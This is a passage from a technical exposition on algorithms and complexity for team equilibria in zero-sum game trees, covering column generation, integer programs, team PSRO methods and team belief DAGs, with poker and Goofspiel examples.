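| Correlated strategies (TMECor) | NP-complete | $\Delta_2^P$-complete |
| Independent strategies (TME) | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

A correlated team that faces one player can prove that it can guarantee a given value by showing its strategy. As explained earlier, the strategy needs no more joint plans than the opponent has sequences, so it is short to write down. A computer can check the guarantee by finding the opponent's best reply, which is easy for a single player with perfect recall. Celli and Gatti conclude that all the difficulty lies in choosing the joint plans.

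If the opponents are also a team, checking the guarantee requires finding their joint best response, which is itself NP-hard. The question then belongs to a complexity class that theorists believe is larger than NP.

- **$\Delta_2^P$ ("Delta-2-P")** contains the questions that an algorithm could answer in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to any questions in NP along the way.
- **$\Sigma_2^P$ ("Sigma-2-P")** contains questions of the form "Is there a choice that works against every possible reply?", where a computer can quickly check whether a given choice works against a given reply.

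Every question in NP is also in $\Delta_2^P$, and every question in $\Delta_2^P$ is also in $\Sigma_2^P$.

The minimax theorem helps explain why correlation makes it easier to decide whether team A can guarantee $v$. With correlated strategies, either A has a strategy that achieves at least $v$ against every joint plan of B, or B has a strategy that keeps A below $v$ whichever joint plan A uses. A single strategy can therefore prove either answer. With independent strategies, B may be able to keep A below $v$ only by replying to the particular strategy that A has committed to, so there may be no single strategy of B that proves a "no".

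#### The upper bound for correlated teams

To show that the correlated question belongs to $\Delta_2^P$, Carminati and colleagues use the ellipsoid method to search for a realization vector $\omega$ that guarantees A at least $v$. Each proposed vector has to pass two tests:

1. **Does it hold up against every joint plan of B?** The algorithm finds B's joint best response to $\omega$. If this leaves A with less than $v$, it gives a violated constraint.
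2. **Can A produce it?** The vector must lie in the polytope of A's realization vectors. By the equivalence of separation and optimization, the algorithm can test this if it can find the joint plan of A that maximizes any given weighted sum of the vector's entries. This is again a joint best response, with the weights in place of payoffs.

Both tests can be done by answering questions in NP, such as "Is there a joint plan that earns at least 5?" The algorithm can find a best plan one action at a time by repeating the question with some actions fixed in advance. This gives an exact answer after polynomially many questions.

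#### The lower bounds

To prove that the correlated question is among the hardest in $\Delta_2^P$, Carminati and colleagues build a game in which both teams try to find the largest satisfying assignment of a formula. Each assignment is read as a binary number, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Chance draws three variables, and three members of each team each declare a value for one of them. Large penalties discourage teammates from contradicting each other or making a clause false. Declaring a variable true earns a reward, which doubles from each digit to the next more significant one.

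Team A also receives a small penalty if it declares the last digit false. B can always copy A's strategy, which cancels the rewards, so the value for A is never above 0. It is exactly 0 if the largest satisfying assignment ends in 1, and negative otherwise. The obvious way to find that last digit is to determine the digits in order from the most significant, asking one NP question for each. The later questions depend on the earlier answers, as they may in any problem in $\Delta_2^P$.

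The proof also works without chance moves. Each team gets one more member, and the two new members secretly name numbers, which are added modulo the number of variables to select the variables. If either team chooses its numbers uniformly at random, the selection is uniform whatever the other team does.

For independent strategies, the corresponding question is whether A can set its variables so that a formula is true however B sets the others. Teammates who toss separate coins will sometimes contradict each other and be penalized, so A does best to always play one assignment. B then replies to that assignment, as in the definition of $\Sigma_2^P$. With a shared coin, A could switch between assignments without contradictions, and B would have to reply without knowing which one A had drawn.

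#### What the classification assumes

These results imply that the problems are intractable if P, the class of questions a computer can answer in polynomial time, differs from NP, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. If P equaled NP, $\Delta_2^P$ and $\Sigma_2^P$ would also equal P, and every problem in the table would be tractable.

The table also assumes that the input is a game tree. When the input is a full payoff table, the problem for correlated teams can be solved in polynomial time, but finding a TME is still NP-hard. With this input, even finding any Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two teams of two. Anagnostides and colleagues proved this in June 2026, a year after describing the case as wide open.

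### Games that remain tractable

The problem is still easy for some teams with private information. Farina and Sandholm (2020), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, devised the triangle-free condition for two players with separate interests who receive advice from a mediator. The condition also applies to a team of two, because the team can use the same joint distributions as the mediator.

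Farina and Sandholm prove that equations like those of the sequence form are enough to describe these distributions if and only if every corner of the polytope they define has only 0s and 1s as coordinates, which makes it the vector of a single joint plan. In the CHSH game, the Popescu–Rohrlich box is a corner with some coordinates equal to 1/2, so the equations are not enough there.

Three small games from the paper show where the difference arises. In each, chance tosses a coin, Player 1 sees the result and goes left or right, and then Player 2 goes left or right.

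| What Player 2 sees | Links between information sets | Triangle-free? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Yes |
| The coin | 2 | Yes |
| Player 1's move | 4 | No |

When Player 2 sees nothing, every valid vector can be built by splitting probabilities in two steps. The first step divides a probability of 1 between Player 2's two actions. The second divides each of those amounts between Player 1's two actions, separately for heads and for tails, so Player 2's totals are the same in both cases. When Player 2 sees Player 1's move, as in the signalling game, no order of splitting ensures that all the totals agree.

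Farina and Sandholm prove that every two-player game with public chance moves, whose results both players see, is triangle-free, even if the players hide their own moves from each other. Hidden moves matter little for a team because each member can work out the partner's moves from the joint plan. Some games with private chance moves are also triangle-free, as the first row of the table shows.

The theorem covers only two players and chance, not a team facing an opponent. If an opponent chose the two questions in the CHSH game, there would be no chance moves, but Alice and Bob would still receive different information and all four links would remain. For a team, one therefore has to test the triangle-free condition directly. Farina and colleagues note that this can be done in polynomial time by checking every choice of two information sets from each teammate.

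Goofspiel passes the test whichever two of its three players form the team, because the prize cards are revealed publicly and the players learn about earlier bids only through public announcements. Three-card Kuhn poker fails it. Suppose that one colluder might hold the jack or the queen, and the other the jack or the king. They cannot both hold the jack, but the other three combinations are possible, and the test allows at most two.

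A polynomial-size program can still be very large. For two-player Goofspiel with five ranks of cards, Farina and Sandholm's description has about 36 million variables. When they used it to compute a correlated equilibrium, a commercial solver needed about 200 gigabytes of memory and more than 20 minutes per iteration. An iterative method that exploits the step-by-step splitting took about six seconds per iteration and came close to satisfying the constraints within minutes.

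Another tractable class is zero-sum games in which both coordinators have A-loss recall (defined in the previous section). Carminati and colleagues show that their algorithm solves these games in polynomial time. For poker and other games outside both classes, its running time depends on the information complexity $k$ (see the section on tracking what teammates know in common).

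## Solving the program by adding joint plans one at a time

A team always has an optimal strategy that uses few joint plans, so its linear program could leave out nearly all the plans if the team knew which ones to keep. Column generation finds the useful plans gradually. It solves the program for a short list of plans, uses the solution to find a plan that would do better, adds that plan to the list and repeats. The method gets its name because each joint plan has its own column in the linear program. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson proposed it for network flows in 1958, and Celli and Gatti first applied it to teams in game trees.

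### How the method works

Team A starts with a list $L$ containing at least one joint plan. Each round has four steps:

1. Solve A's linear program using only the plans in $L$. The solution is a distribution over the list, with a guarantee $v_L$.
2. Read off the solution $y$ of the dual program, which solvers compute at the same time. This is B's best strategy against a team that can use only the plans in $L$, and it holds each of those plans to at most $v_L$.
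3. Find A's joint best response to $y$ among all its joint plans, and call its payoff $w$.
4. If $w$ is greater than $v_L$, add the new plan to $L$ and start another round. If $w$ equals $v_L$, stop.

Two-against-two pennies takes two rounds if A starts with HH alone.

| Round | A's list | A's guarantee | B's strategy from the dual | A's joint best response | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
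| 1 | HH | 0 | Always TT | TT | 1 |
| 2 | HH, TT | 1/2 | HH or TT, each with probability 1/2 | HH or TT | 1/2 |

In the second round, no plan earns more than 1/2, so the method stops with the fair shared coin and never adds HT or TH.

By weak duality, the value of the game, $v^*$, lies between A's guarantee $v_L$ and the cap $w$ that B's strategy enforces. When $v_L = w$, both equal $v^*$, so the answer is exact. Until then, the team's guarantee falls short of the optimum by at most the gap $w - v_L$. After the first round in the pennies game, for instance, A knows that the value lies between 0 and 1. A team that would accept a loss of $\varepsilon$ can stop once the gap is at most $\varepsilon$.

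The method never adds the same plan twice, because every plan already in the list earns at most $v_L$ against $y$ and a new plan has to earn more. Since A has finitely many joint plans, the method must eventually stop. The number of rounds could in principle be very large, but in practice it isn't. In three-player Kuhn poker with 12 cards, Zhang, An and Černý needed only 52 rounds in *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games*.

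During most rounds, any plan that earns more than $v_L$ is an improvement, so the team needs the true best response only to confirm that it can stop.

The program in step 1 stays small when the team faces a single opponent, because it needs only one constraint per opponent sequence. All the exact methods below were tested on single-opponent games. If the opponents are also a team, B also needs its own growing list of joint plans, and each round requires computing a joint best response for each team.

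### The joint best response as an integer program

Finding a joint best response is NP-hard, so these methods use integer programming software to do it. An integer program is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, those unknowns are binary (either 0 or 1).

Suppose the opponent's strategy is fixed. For each final position $z$, let $g(z)$ be the team's payoff there, multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent make the choices leading to $z$. Let $q_i(z)$ be the probability that teammate $i$ makes his or her own choices on that path. Celli and Gatti find the best joint plan by solving

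$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_z g(z)\,\omega[z]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \omega[z]\le q_i(z) &&\text{for every teammate } i \text{ and final position } z,\\
& q_i \text{ satisfies the sequence-form equations} &&\text{for every teammate } i,\\
& \omega[z]\in\{0,1\} &&\text{for every final position } z .
\end{aligned}$$

The team can count the payoff at $z$ only if every teammate's plan leads there. The payoffs must not be negative, because otherwise the program could set $\omega[z]$ to 0 at a position where the team loses, even though its plan leads there. Adding a large enough constant to every payoff makes them all nonnegative without changing which plan is best.

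Solvers usually start with the relaxation, an ordinary linear program in which the binary unknowns may take any value from 0 to 1. Its optimum is an upper limit on what any joint plan can earn. If some of the binary unknowns come out as fractions, the solver picks one and splits the problem in two, setting the unknown to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other. It can discard a branch whose upper limit is no higher than the value of a plan it has already found. Solving time depends mainly on the number of binary unknowns and how close the upper limits are to the true optimal values.

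On Celli and Gatti's random three-player games, the method solved trees with more than 2,000 final positions within an hour, whereas writing out the full table of joint plans was impractical for trees five moves deep. But the program has a binary unknown for every final position, and card games have many final positions, with 17,160 in three-player Kuhn poker with 12 cards.

### Fixing only one teammate's choices

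Only one member of a two-player team needs binary unknowns. Once that member's plan is fixed, the other faces an ordinary single-player problem, which a linear program can solve. *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* uses this fact in a second integer program. For each sequence $\sigma$ of the first teammate, an unknown $w[\sigma]$ stands for the payoff the team collects at final positions where $\sigma$ is that teammate's last sequence:

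$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_\sigma w[\sigma]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & w[\sigma]\le \sum_{z\text{ reached by }\sigma} g(z)\,q_2(z),\\
& w[\sigma]\le M\,q_1[\sigma],\qquad q_1[\sigma]\in\{0,1\},
\end{aligned}$$

with the sequence-form equations for both teammates. $M$ is a number at least as large as any payoff. If the first teammate does not play $\sigma$, the second constraint sets $w[\sigma]$ to 0. In the 12-card game, this reduces the number of binary unknowns from 17,160 to 97.

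The second teammate's probabilities can now be fractions, so the solution may be a partly randomized plan, in which one teammate follows a fixed plan and the other randomizes alone. Each such plan is equivalent to a mixture of ordinary joint plans, so it gives the team no new strategies, but it can replace several ordinary plans. For example, the earlier poker player bets 30 percent of the time with a jack and 80 percent with a queen. To match this with deterministic plans, a team would need to mix three: bet with both cards, bet only with the queen, and bet with neither.

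The same paper introduced fictitious team play, which avoids solving a linear program over the whole list in each round. It adapts fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, the team finds a joint best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies, and the opponent then does the same against the team's average. The averages converge to an equilibrium. After $t$ rounds, the team has $t$ equally weighted plans and draws one of them before the game.

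Convergence can be slow, even in the pennies game. After an odd number of rounds, team A cannot have chosen HH and TT equally often, so its guarantee is still below 1/2. Column generation finds the right probabilities as soon as both plans are in the list.

The tests used three-player Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, a larger game with two rounds of betting and one face-up shared card. The opponent moved second. Fictitious team play had 15 seconds to find each best response and used the best plan found by then.

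| Game | Fictitious team play, to within 1% of the payoff range | Column generation, exact |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 4 cards | 30 s | 9 s |
| Kuhn, 5 cards | 4 min 15 s | 1 min 58 s |
| Kuhn, 6 cards | 8 min 30 s | 25 min 26 s |
| Kuhn, 7 cards | 6 min 31 s | 2 h 50 min |
| Leduc, 9 cards | 1 h 35 min | Out of memory |
| Leduc, 12 cards | 6 h 51 min | Out of memory |

Payoffs in the Kuhn games span 6 chips, so the permitted error of 1 percent is 0.06 chips. That is about twice the 0.03 chips per hand that the team earned by colluding in the seven-card game. In the 12-card Leduc game, the team won 0.14 chips when both sides played their average strategies, but it could lose 0.03 to an opponent who replied optimally to its strategy.

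### Closer upper limits

Zhang, An and Černý kept the binary unknowns for all but one teammate and made the relaxation much more accurate. Relaxing Celli and Gatti's program can set the upper limit on A's payoff too high. In the pennies game, if B always plays HT, every joint plan earns A exactly 1. But the relaxation lets each member of A choose heads and tails with probability 1/2 each. The constraints then allow $\omega=1/2$ for all four joint plans, so the upper limit is 2.

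The four numbers ought to add up to 1. Zhang, An and Černý enforce this with what they call associated constraints. When a teammate has to act, the probabilities that the team reaches each of the following moves must add up to the probability that it reached the decision. In the pennies game, for example,

$$\omega[HH]+\omega[HT]=q_1[H],\qquad \omega[TH]+\omega[TT]=q_1[T].$$

These equations lower the limit from 2 to 1, the correct value. The 2018 program could not include them because its unknowns $w[\sigma]$ combine probabilities with payoffs, so those unknowns need not add up in this way.

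The effect on running times was very large. The next table shows how long column generation took with each integer program on the same computer, for three-player Kuhn poker with the opponent moving last.

| Cards | Celli and Gatti's program | The 2018 program | New program without associated constraints | New program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8 s | 1.2 s | 2.1 s | 0.7 s |
| 6 | over 5 h | 12 s | 20 s | 2 s |
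| 8 | over 5 h | 210 s | 497 s | 4 s |
| 10 | over 5 h | 3,541 s | 10,530 s | 5 s |
| 12 | over 5 h | over 5 h | over 5 h | 10 s |

Almost all of the gain came from the associated constraints, without which the new program was slower than the 2018 one. Letting one teammate randomize inside a plan made no real difference in these games, but it reduced the time by 25% to 60% in the larger Leduc games where runs finished both with and without it.

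Column generation also outperformed fictitious team play. In four-card Kuhn poker, it found the exact answer in under a second, while the error of fictitious team play was still above 0.04 percent of the payoff range after 100 hours.

The method works for teams of any size. In seven-player Kuhn poker with seven cards, it found the best strategy for six colluders in 56 seconds. The colluders had a choice only at their first move and always called after that, which kept the game manageable.

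There are infinitely many partly randomized plans, so it is not obvious that the method must stop. Zhang, An and Černý prove that it does. If a partly randomized plan is a best response, so is each of the deterministic joint plans it mixes. Suppose the method later added a different mixture of the same deterministic plans. Each of them would then earn more than the current value, and so would the earlier mixture. But no plan already in the list can earn more than the current value. Each new plan must therefore mix a new set of deterministic plans, and there are finitely many sets. For four-card Kuhn poker, the upper bound from this argument is more than 280 billion rounds, but the method took 14.

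### Skipping the integer program when possible

Farina and colleagues developed a similar method for teams of two at about the same time. They describe a strategy by the probability that the teammates follow each compatible pair of sequences, and they require these probabilities to satisfy the sequence-form-like equations from the section on game trees. For two teammates, these equations are equivalent to the associated constraints. If one teammate's own sequence probabilities must also be 0 or 1, the only strategies left are partly randomized plans.

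The CHSH game shows why the binary unknowns are still necessary. The Popescu–Rohrlich box satisfies all the equations, so the relaxation has an optimum of 1 instead of 3/4. In the box, Bob gives each answer with probability 1/2. Requiring each of these probabilities to be 0 or 1 rules out the box and lowers the optimum to 3/4.

In many games the relaxation already gives a valid plan, so Farina and colleagues solve it first and run the integer program only if the result is not valid. In Goofspiel they never needed the integer program, because the game is triangle-free. In nine-card Leduc poker, the relaxation was enough in 20 rounds, and they needed the integer program in 171.

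To get a better starting list, the method also has all three players practise against each other before the first round and collects the joint plans that the teammates use. The players learn with CFR+, an algorithm developed for two-player poker. CFR+ isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium in team games, but a poor starting list can only slow the method down. Starting this way cut the running time from about four minutes to 72 seconds in a three-faced version of liar's dice, a bluffing game about hidden dice, but nearly doubled it in one version of Leduc poker.

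The researchers compared their method with Celli and Gatti's, with a limit of six hours per game and the opponent moving last.

| Game | Celli and Gatti (2018) | Farina and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 4 cards | 27 s | 0.001 s |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | over 6 h | 5 s |
| Goofspiel, 3 ranks | 29 min 38 s | 1.2 s |
| Liar's dice, 3 faces | over 6 h | 1 min 12 s |
| Leduc, 9 cards | over 6 h | 2 min 23 s |
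| Leduc, 12 cards | over 6 h | 1 h 7 min |
| Liar's dice, 4 faces | over 6 h | over 6 h |

Zhang, An and Černý expected the two new methods to perform about equally well for teams of two, since their constraints are equivalent. The running times were similar in 12-card Kuhn poker, at 5 and 10 seconds. In nine-card Leduc poker, however, Zhang, An and Černý reported a slower time, 82 minutes, despite using a faster computer. The better starting list and the skipped integer programs may explain part of the difference, but nobody tested the two methods side by side.

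### A handful of plans is often enough

An optimal strategy never needs more joint plans than the opponent has sequences, and it often needs far fewer. Farina and colleagues measured this by limiting the team to one, two or three partly randomized plans, letting it choose both the plans and their probabilities, and computing the most it could guarantee.

| Game, with the opponent moving last | 1 plan | 2 plans | 3 plans | No limit |
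|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 12 cards | −0.0227 | −0.0153 | −0.0141 | −0.0140 |
| Goofspiel, 3 ranks | 0.2389 | 0.2534 | 0.2534 | 0.2534 |
| Liar's dice, 3 faces | 0.2716 | 0.2840 | 0.2840 | 0.2840 |
| Leduc, 9 cards | 0.1461 | 0.1672 | 0.1910 | 0.2148 |
| Leduc, 6 cards, 2 raises | 0.2609 | 0.3682 | 0.4703 | 0.5155 |

In Goofspiel the theoretical limit is 1,630 plans, but two are enough. Two human players could remember such a strategy and choose between the plans with one toss of a weighted coin. Farina and colleagues conclude that two or three plans come close to the optimum in every game. This somewhat overstates the result for Leduc poker, where three plans secure only about nine tenths of the best guarantee. The experiments also provide little evidence about larger games, because the program that chooses the best few plans is hard to solve and often ran out of time on Leduc poker.

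The column for one plan also gives an upper bound on how much a team can gain by sharing random numbers. A team with only one plan has nothing to draw beforehand, since one member follows a fixed plan and the other randomizes alone. Their strategies are independent, so the team-maxmin equilibrium (TME) must guarantee at least as much as the single plan does. Sharing random numbers can therefore add at most 0.0145 to the team's guarantee in Goofspiel. It adds nothing in three-card Kuhn poker, because a single plan already achieves the optimum.

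This conflicts with an estimate by Zhang, An and Černý. For 12-card Kuhn poker, they put the team's payoff at −0.055 with independent strategies and −0.014 with correlated ones, a difference of 0.041. But a single partly randomized plan guarantees −0.0227, so the true difference is at most 0.009. Their calculation of the TME allowed an error of up to 0.06, which is larger than the difference they were measuring.

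### Learning the best responses

Video games and simulated football have far too many positions for an integer program to find an exact best response. Researchers instead find an approximate one with reinforcement learning, in which a computer player improves by trial and error. The result is a policy, usually a neural network that turns what a player sees into probabilities for the available actions.

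The standard framework is Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017 for games between individual players. Each side keeps a list of policies. The method estimates a payoff table by playing the policies against each other, solves the table as an ordinary zero-sum game, trains a new policy for each side against the other's resulting mixture, and adds the new policies to the lists. *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2023) extended this to two teams, using cooperative reinforcement learning to train teammates together. Before a game, each team draws one joint policy from its list and all its members follow it, so the team still plays a correlated team strategy.

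The team loses both bounds that column generation provides. The lower bound fails because the payoff table includes only opposing policies already in the list. In two-against-two pennies, if both teams' lists contain only HH, the value of the table is 1, although A's strategy guarantees only 0. The upper bound fails because training may miss the best response, so failing to find a better policy does not show that the current strategies are optimal. The payoffs in the table are also estimates from a limited number of games.

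#### Teammates with different roles

Learning is easier if all teammates share a single policy, as they do in Team-PSRO according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games*. They show that this can stop the method too early when teammates have different roles. In their example, two teams of two play rock-paper-scissors, and each member chooses *a* or *b*:

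- If both members choose *a*, the team plays rock.
- If the first chooses *a* and the second *b*, the team plays paper.
- If the first chooses *b*, the team plays scissors, whatever the second does.

Suppose both teams start with rock. The best response is paper, but this requires the two members to act differently. If they share a policy that chooses *a* with probability $x$, the team plays paper with probability $x(1-x)$ and scissors with probability $1-x$. Against rock, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its expected payoff is

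$$x(1-x)-(1-x)=-(1-x)^2 .$$

This is never positive, and it reaches 0 only at $x=1$, which is rock again. The method finds no improvement and stops, although a team that played paper would win every time. The argument assumes that the shared policy has no input identifying the member it is acting for. A network with that input could output different strategies for the two members.

Liu and colleagues give each member a separate policy and train the members one after another, each accounting for the changes earlier members have made. They prove that the team's payoff does not fall during this training. Their method, Heterogeneous-PSRO, found the equilibrium of the rock-paper-scissors game. In another small game, the two teams could together gain less than 0.000001 by switching to best responses, compared with about 2.95 under Team-PSRO.

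Steady improvement does not ensure that a team finds its best joint plan, because the members may reach a point where they could gain only by changing their individual plans together.

Heterogeneous-PSRO also did better in larger games. On three StarCraft maps, Liu and colleagues report that the teams' possible gains from switching strategies fell to about zero, while those under Team-PSRO stayed much higher. Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game that large, so these estimates are only as reliable as the opponents used to measure them. For simulated five-a-side football, Liu and colleagues compared ratings and goal differences instead of estimating possible gains. Heterogeneous-PSRO beat its rivals on both measures, but these results don't show how well it could do against an opponent trained to beat it.

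#### Signals and very large teams

A team can also do without a list by giving each member one policy that takes a shared random signal as an extra input. The team draws the signal before the game, and it serves the same purpose as the envelope number. But the members may never learn to use it. In the pennies game, if both ignore the signal and toss their own coins, neither gains by following it alone, so the rewards give neither a reason to start.

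When a team is very large, even training its members one after another takes too long. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions and Online Opponent Modeling* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025) treats each team as a continuous population instead of tracking every individual. Its algorithm, MF-MAPPO, adapts PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to zero-sum games between such teams. The approximation suits large groups of similar agents, such as swarms, better than a small team like a pair of bridge defenders, where each player's hand matters.

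## Solving the game by tracking what teammates know in common

Column generation works with a short list of joint plans. Another family of methods describes all of the team's strategies at once by changing what the coordinator sees. In the section on game trees, the coordinator knew one colluder's card while that colluder acted, then forgot it when the partner's turn came. A coordinator who never sees any cards has nothing to forget, so the usual methods for players with perfect recall apply again. But because the right action depends on the colluder's card, this coordinator must choose an action for every card the colluder might hold.

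### The common-information approach

The idea comes from control theory, where several controllers with different information may run one system, such as a sensor network or a power grid. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator who sees only the information all the controllers share. At each step, the coordinator gives each controller a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each set of private observations the controller might have.

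For example, suppose two controllers both see a common signal, which is 0 or 1. Each also sees a private signal, again 0 or 1, and then picks one of two actions. A controller's strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of signals, so each controller has $2^4=16$ strategies and the pair has 256. The coordinator can treat the two values of the common signal as separate problems. In each problem, a prescription assigns an action to each value of the controller's private signal, so each controller has four prescriptions and the pair has 16. The coordinator can therefore find the best strategy by checking $16+16=32$ pairs of prescriptions instead of 256 pairs of strategies.

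Each controller can work out the coordinator's prescriptions alone, because they depend only on common information, which every controller has, so no actual coordinator is needed. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists earlier uses of the same idea for particular kinds of shared information, such as the state of the system when controllers learn it after a delay.

Nayyar's controllers form one team without an opponent. Their coordinator can track the probability of each hidden state and find the best prescriptions by working backwards from the last step. With an opponent, those probabilities would depend on the opponent's strategy, which the team does not know. *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* uses probabilities of this kind for two opposing teams and obtains bounds on what each can secure. The bounds equal the value of the game if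 it has one.

Carminati and colleagues use sets of possible positions in place of probabilities. Each set depends only on the team's own plan and what its members observe, so the coordinator can track it without knowing how the opponents play. The method grew out of two lines of work from 2022, one of them Zhang and Sandholm's. *Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2022) combined and improved the two.

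### A coordinator at the poker table

Carminati and colleagues illustrate the method with three-player poker in which two players collude. An imaginary coordinator sees every bet, check and fold, but no private cards. When a colluder has to act, the coordinator gives an instruction such as "bet with the king, check with the queen or the jack", and the colluder follows the part that matches his or her card. If the colluder bets, the coordinator knows the card is the king. The opponent also sees the bet but does not know the instruction, so he or she cannot be sure which card the colluder holds.

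Nobody can give secret instructions at a real table, so the team draws the coordinator's entire plan before the game, as it would draw an envelope. Both colluders know the plan and see all the bets, so at every turn each can work out what the coordinator would have concluded and what the next instruction would be.

### Beliefs and prescriptions

In a general game tree, the coordinator keeps a belief, which is a set of positions that the game may have reached. A prescription for a belief assigns one action to every information set of the team that shares a position with the belief. If there are five such information sets with two actions each, the coordinator has $2^5=32$ prescriptions to choose from.

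The coordinator must not learn anything that a teammate will later be unable to determine. To enforce this, the method links two positions at the same depth of the tree if some information set of the team contains both, or contains later positions that follow from each. A link means that some teammate, now or later, may be unable to tell the two apart. Because links join only positions at the same depth, the method needs the earlier assumption that all positions in an information set come after the same number of moves.

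Each turn then has three steps:

1. The coordinator chooses a prescription for the current belief.
2. The coordinator lists every position that could come next. Where a teammate acts, only the prescribed action counts. Where chance or an opponent acts, every action counts.
3. The links divide this list into groups. Two positions belong to the same group if a link joins them, directly or through a chain of other positions on the list. The coordinator learns which group contains the true position, and that group becomes the new belief.

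### The signalling game step by step

In the signalling game, Player 1 sees a random bit and publicly announces a bit. Player 2, a teammate, then guesses the random bit. We write 01 for the position in which the random bit is 0 and the announced bit is 1, and label the other positions the same way.

After the chance move, the coordinator's belief contains both possible bits. The two are linked because Player 1 might make the same announcement for both, leaving Player 2 unable to tell them apart. The belief includes both of Player 1's information sets, with two actions at each, so there are four prescriptions.

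| Prescription for Player 1 | Positions that could come next | Coordinator's next belief |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 00, 11 | {00} or {11} |
| Lie | 01, 10 | {01} or {10} |
| Always announce 0 | 00, 10 | {00, 10} |
| Always announce 1 | 01, 11 | {01, 11} |

If Player 1 tells the truth, no link joins 00 and 11, because Player 2 hears a different announcement in each and no teammate acts afterwards. The coordinator therefore learns the bit from the announcement. If Player 1 always announces 0, both remaining positions are in the same information set of Player 2, and the coordinator learns nothing. In every case, the positions in the new belief all lie in one information set, and the coordinator prescribes a guess of 0 or 1.

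When Player 2 hears 0, their information set still contains both 00 and 10, so they can narrow their belief to {00} only if they know the plan.

The coordinator has 12 deterministic plans. "Tell the truth" can lead to two beliefs, with two possible guesses for each, so it gives four plans. "Lie" also gives four, and the other two prescriptions give two each. The team has 16 joint plans, but if Player 1 always announces 0, Player 2's reply to an announcement of 1 never matters. If we treat plans that differ only in such a reply as the same plan, the team also has 12. The secret coin from the earlier solution chooses between two of these 12 plans.

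### Why the new game is equivalent

Carminati and colleagues call the resulting game the belief game. Each team has a coordinator that chooses a prescription at every turn, and the prescription is empty when the team has nothing to decide. Each coordinator remembers all of its own past beliefs and prescriptions, so it has perfect recall.

The belief game is useful only if a coordinator can do exactly what the team can do. It is easy to show that the coordinator can do at least as much, because it can prescribe any joint plan's actions at every belief, and the game will take the same course.

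For the other direction, suppose that the coordinator has a deterministic plan. To turn it into a joint plan, we need a single action for each information set of the team. This would fail if the coordinator could reach two beliefs that both touch the same information set, and prescribed different actions there. But that cannot happen:

1. The coordinator's plan fixes every prescription, so two different beliefs under the same plan can only have parted in step 3 of some turn, when the coordinator learned which group contained the true position.
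2. Step 3 separates positions only if no link joins them.
3. If both beliefs touched the same information set, a link would have joined the earlier positions that lead to it. Step 3 would then have kept those positions in one group.

If we ignore choices that never matter, joint plans therefore match coordinator plans one to one, and matching plans earn the same payoff against every plan of the opponents. A Nash equilibrium of the belief game is a TMECor of the original game.

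Since the coordinator has perfect recall, Kuhn's theorem also applies, so the coordinator can randomize separately at each belief. For example, it can toss a coin to choose between "tell the truth" and "lie", then make a new random draw when Player 2's turn comes. The team still has to share all these random numbers in advance.

### Merging equal beliefs

The belief game can be much larger than the original game because its tree keeps a separate branch for every history of beliefs and prescriptions. It does this even when two histories end in the same belief, after which the coordinator has the same options with the same consequences.

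Merging equal beliefs turns each coordinator's decision tree into a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which Zhang and colleagues named the team belief DAG. Its arrows all point forward in time, so they cannot form a loop, but several may lead to the same point. In the signalling game, two routes lead to the position where the bit, the announcement and the guess are all 0. Player 1's plan can be either to announce the true bit or to always announce 0, and Player 2 guesses 0 in both cases. The tree has a separate copy of this position for each route, and the graph merges them.

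The saving grows quickly when a game has many stages. Carminati and colleagues chain together copies of the signalling game, so that a new round begins whenever play ends at a particular final position. Two routes lead to that position in each round, so the belief game contains the tenth round at least $2^9=512$ times, while the graph contains each round once. In a four-player version of Leduc poker with two teams of two, the belief game has about 986 million positions, while the two teams' graphs have about 314,000 arrows between them. The algorithm builds the graphs directly from the original game, without writing out the belief game's larger tree.

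#### The flow constraints

The graph has two kinds of points. A decision point is a belief at which the coordinator chooses a prescription. An observation point comes right after that choice, and its arrows lead to the beliefs that the coordinator may hold next. For each observation point $p$, let $x[p]$ be the probability that the coordinator's own choices lead there. Let $P_s$ be the observation points with an arrow into the belief $s$, and let $sa$ be the observation point that follows prescription $a$ at $s$. The coordinator's strategies are the nonnegative solutions of

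$$x[\varnothing]=1,\qquad \sum_{p\in P_s}x[p]\;=\;\sum_a x[sa]\quad\text{for every belief } s ,$$

where $\varnothing$ is the starting point. The probability flowing into a belief equals the total that flows out through its prescriptions. An observation point does not divide its flow. It passes the full amount to every belief that might come next, because the coordinator does not control which one does. The sequence form of a single player has the same equations, except that only one arrow leads into each decision point.

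The flow from several arrows can be added up because no deterministic plan can reach a belief by two routes. If two routes meet at a belief, they must have split where the coordinator chose between prescriptions, and such a plan chooses only one.

In the signalling game, let $x[T]$, $x[L]$, $x[Z]$ and $x[O]$ be the probabilities of telling the truth, lying, always announcing 0 and always announcing 1. Let $x[B,g]$ be the probability of reaching belief $B$ and then guessing $g$. Three of the equations are

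$$\begin{aligned}
x[T]+x[L]+x[Z]+x[O]&=1,\\
x[\{00\},0]+x[\{00\},1]&=x[T],\\
x[\{00,10\},0]+x[\{00,10\},1]&=x[Z],
\end{aligned}$$

and four more like the last two cover the remaining beliefs. The team's realization vector adds up the routes to each position. For example, the entry for bit 0, announcement 0 and guess $g$ is

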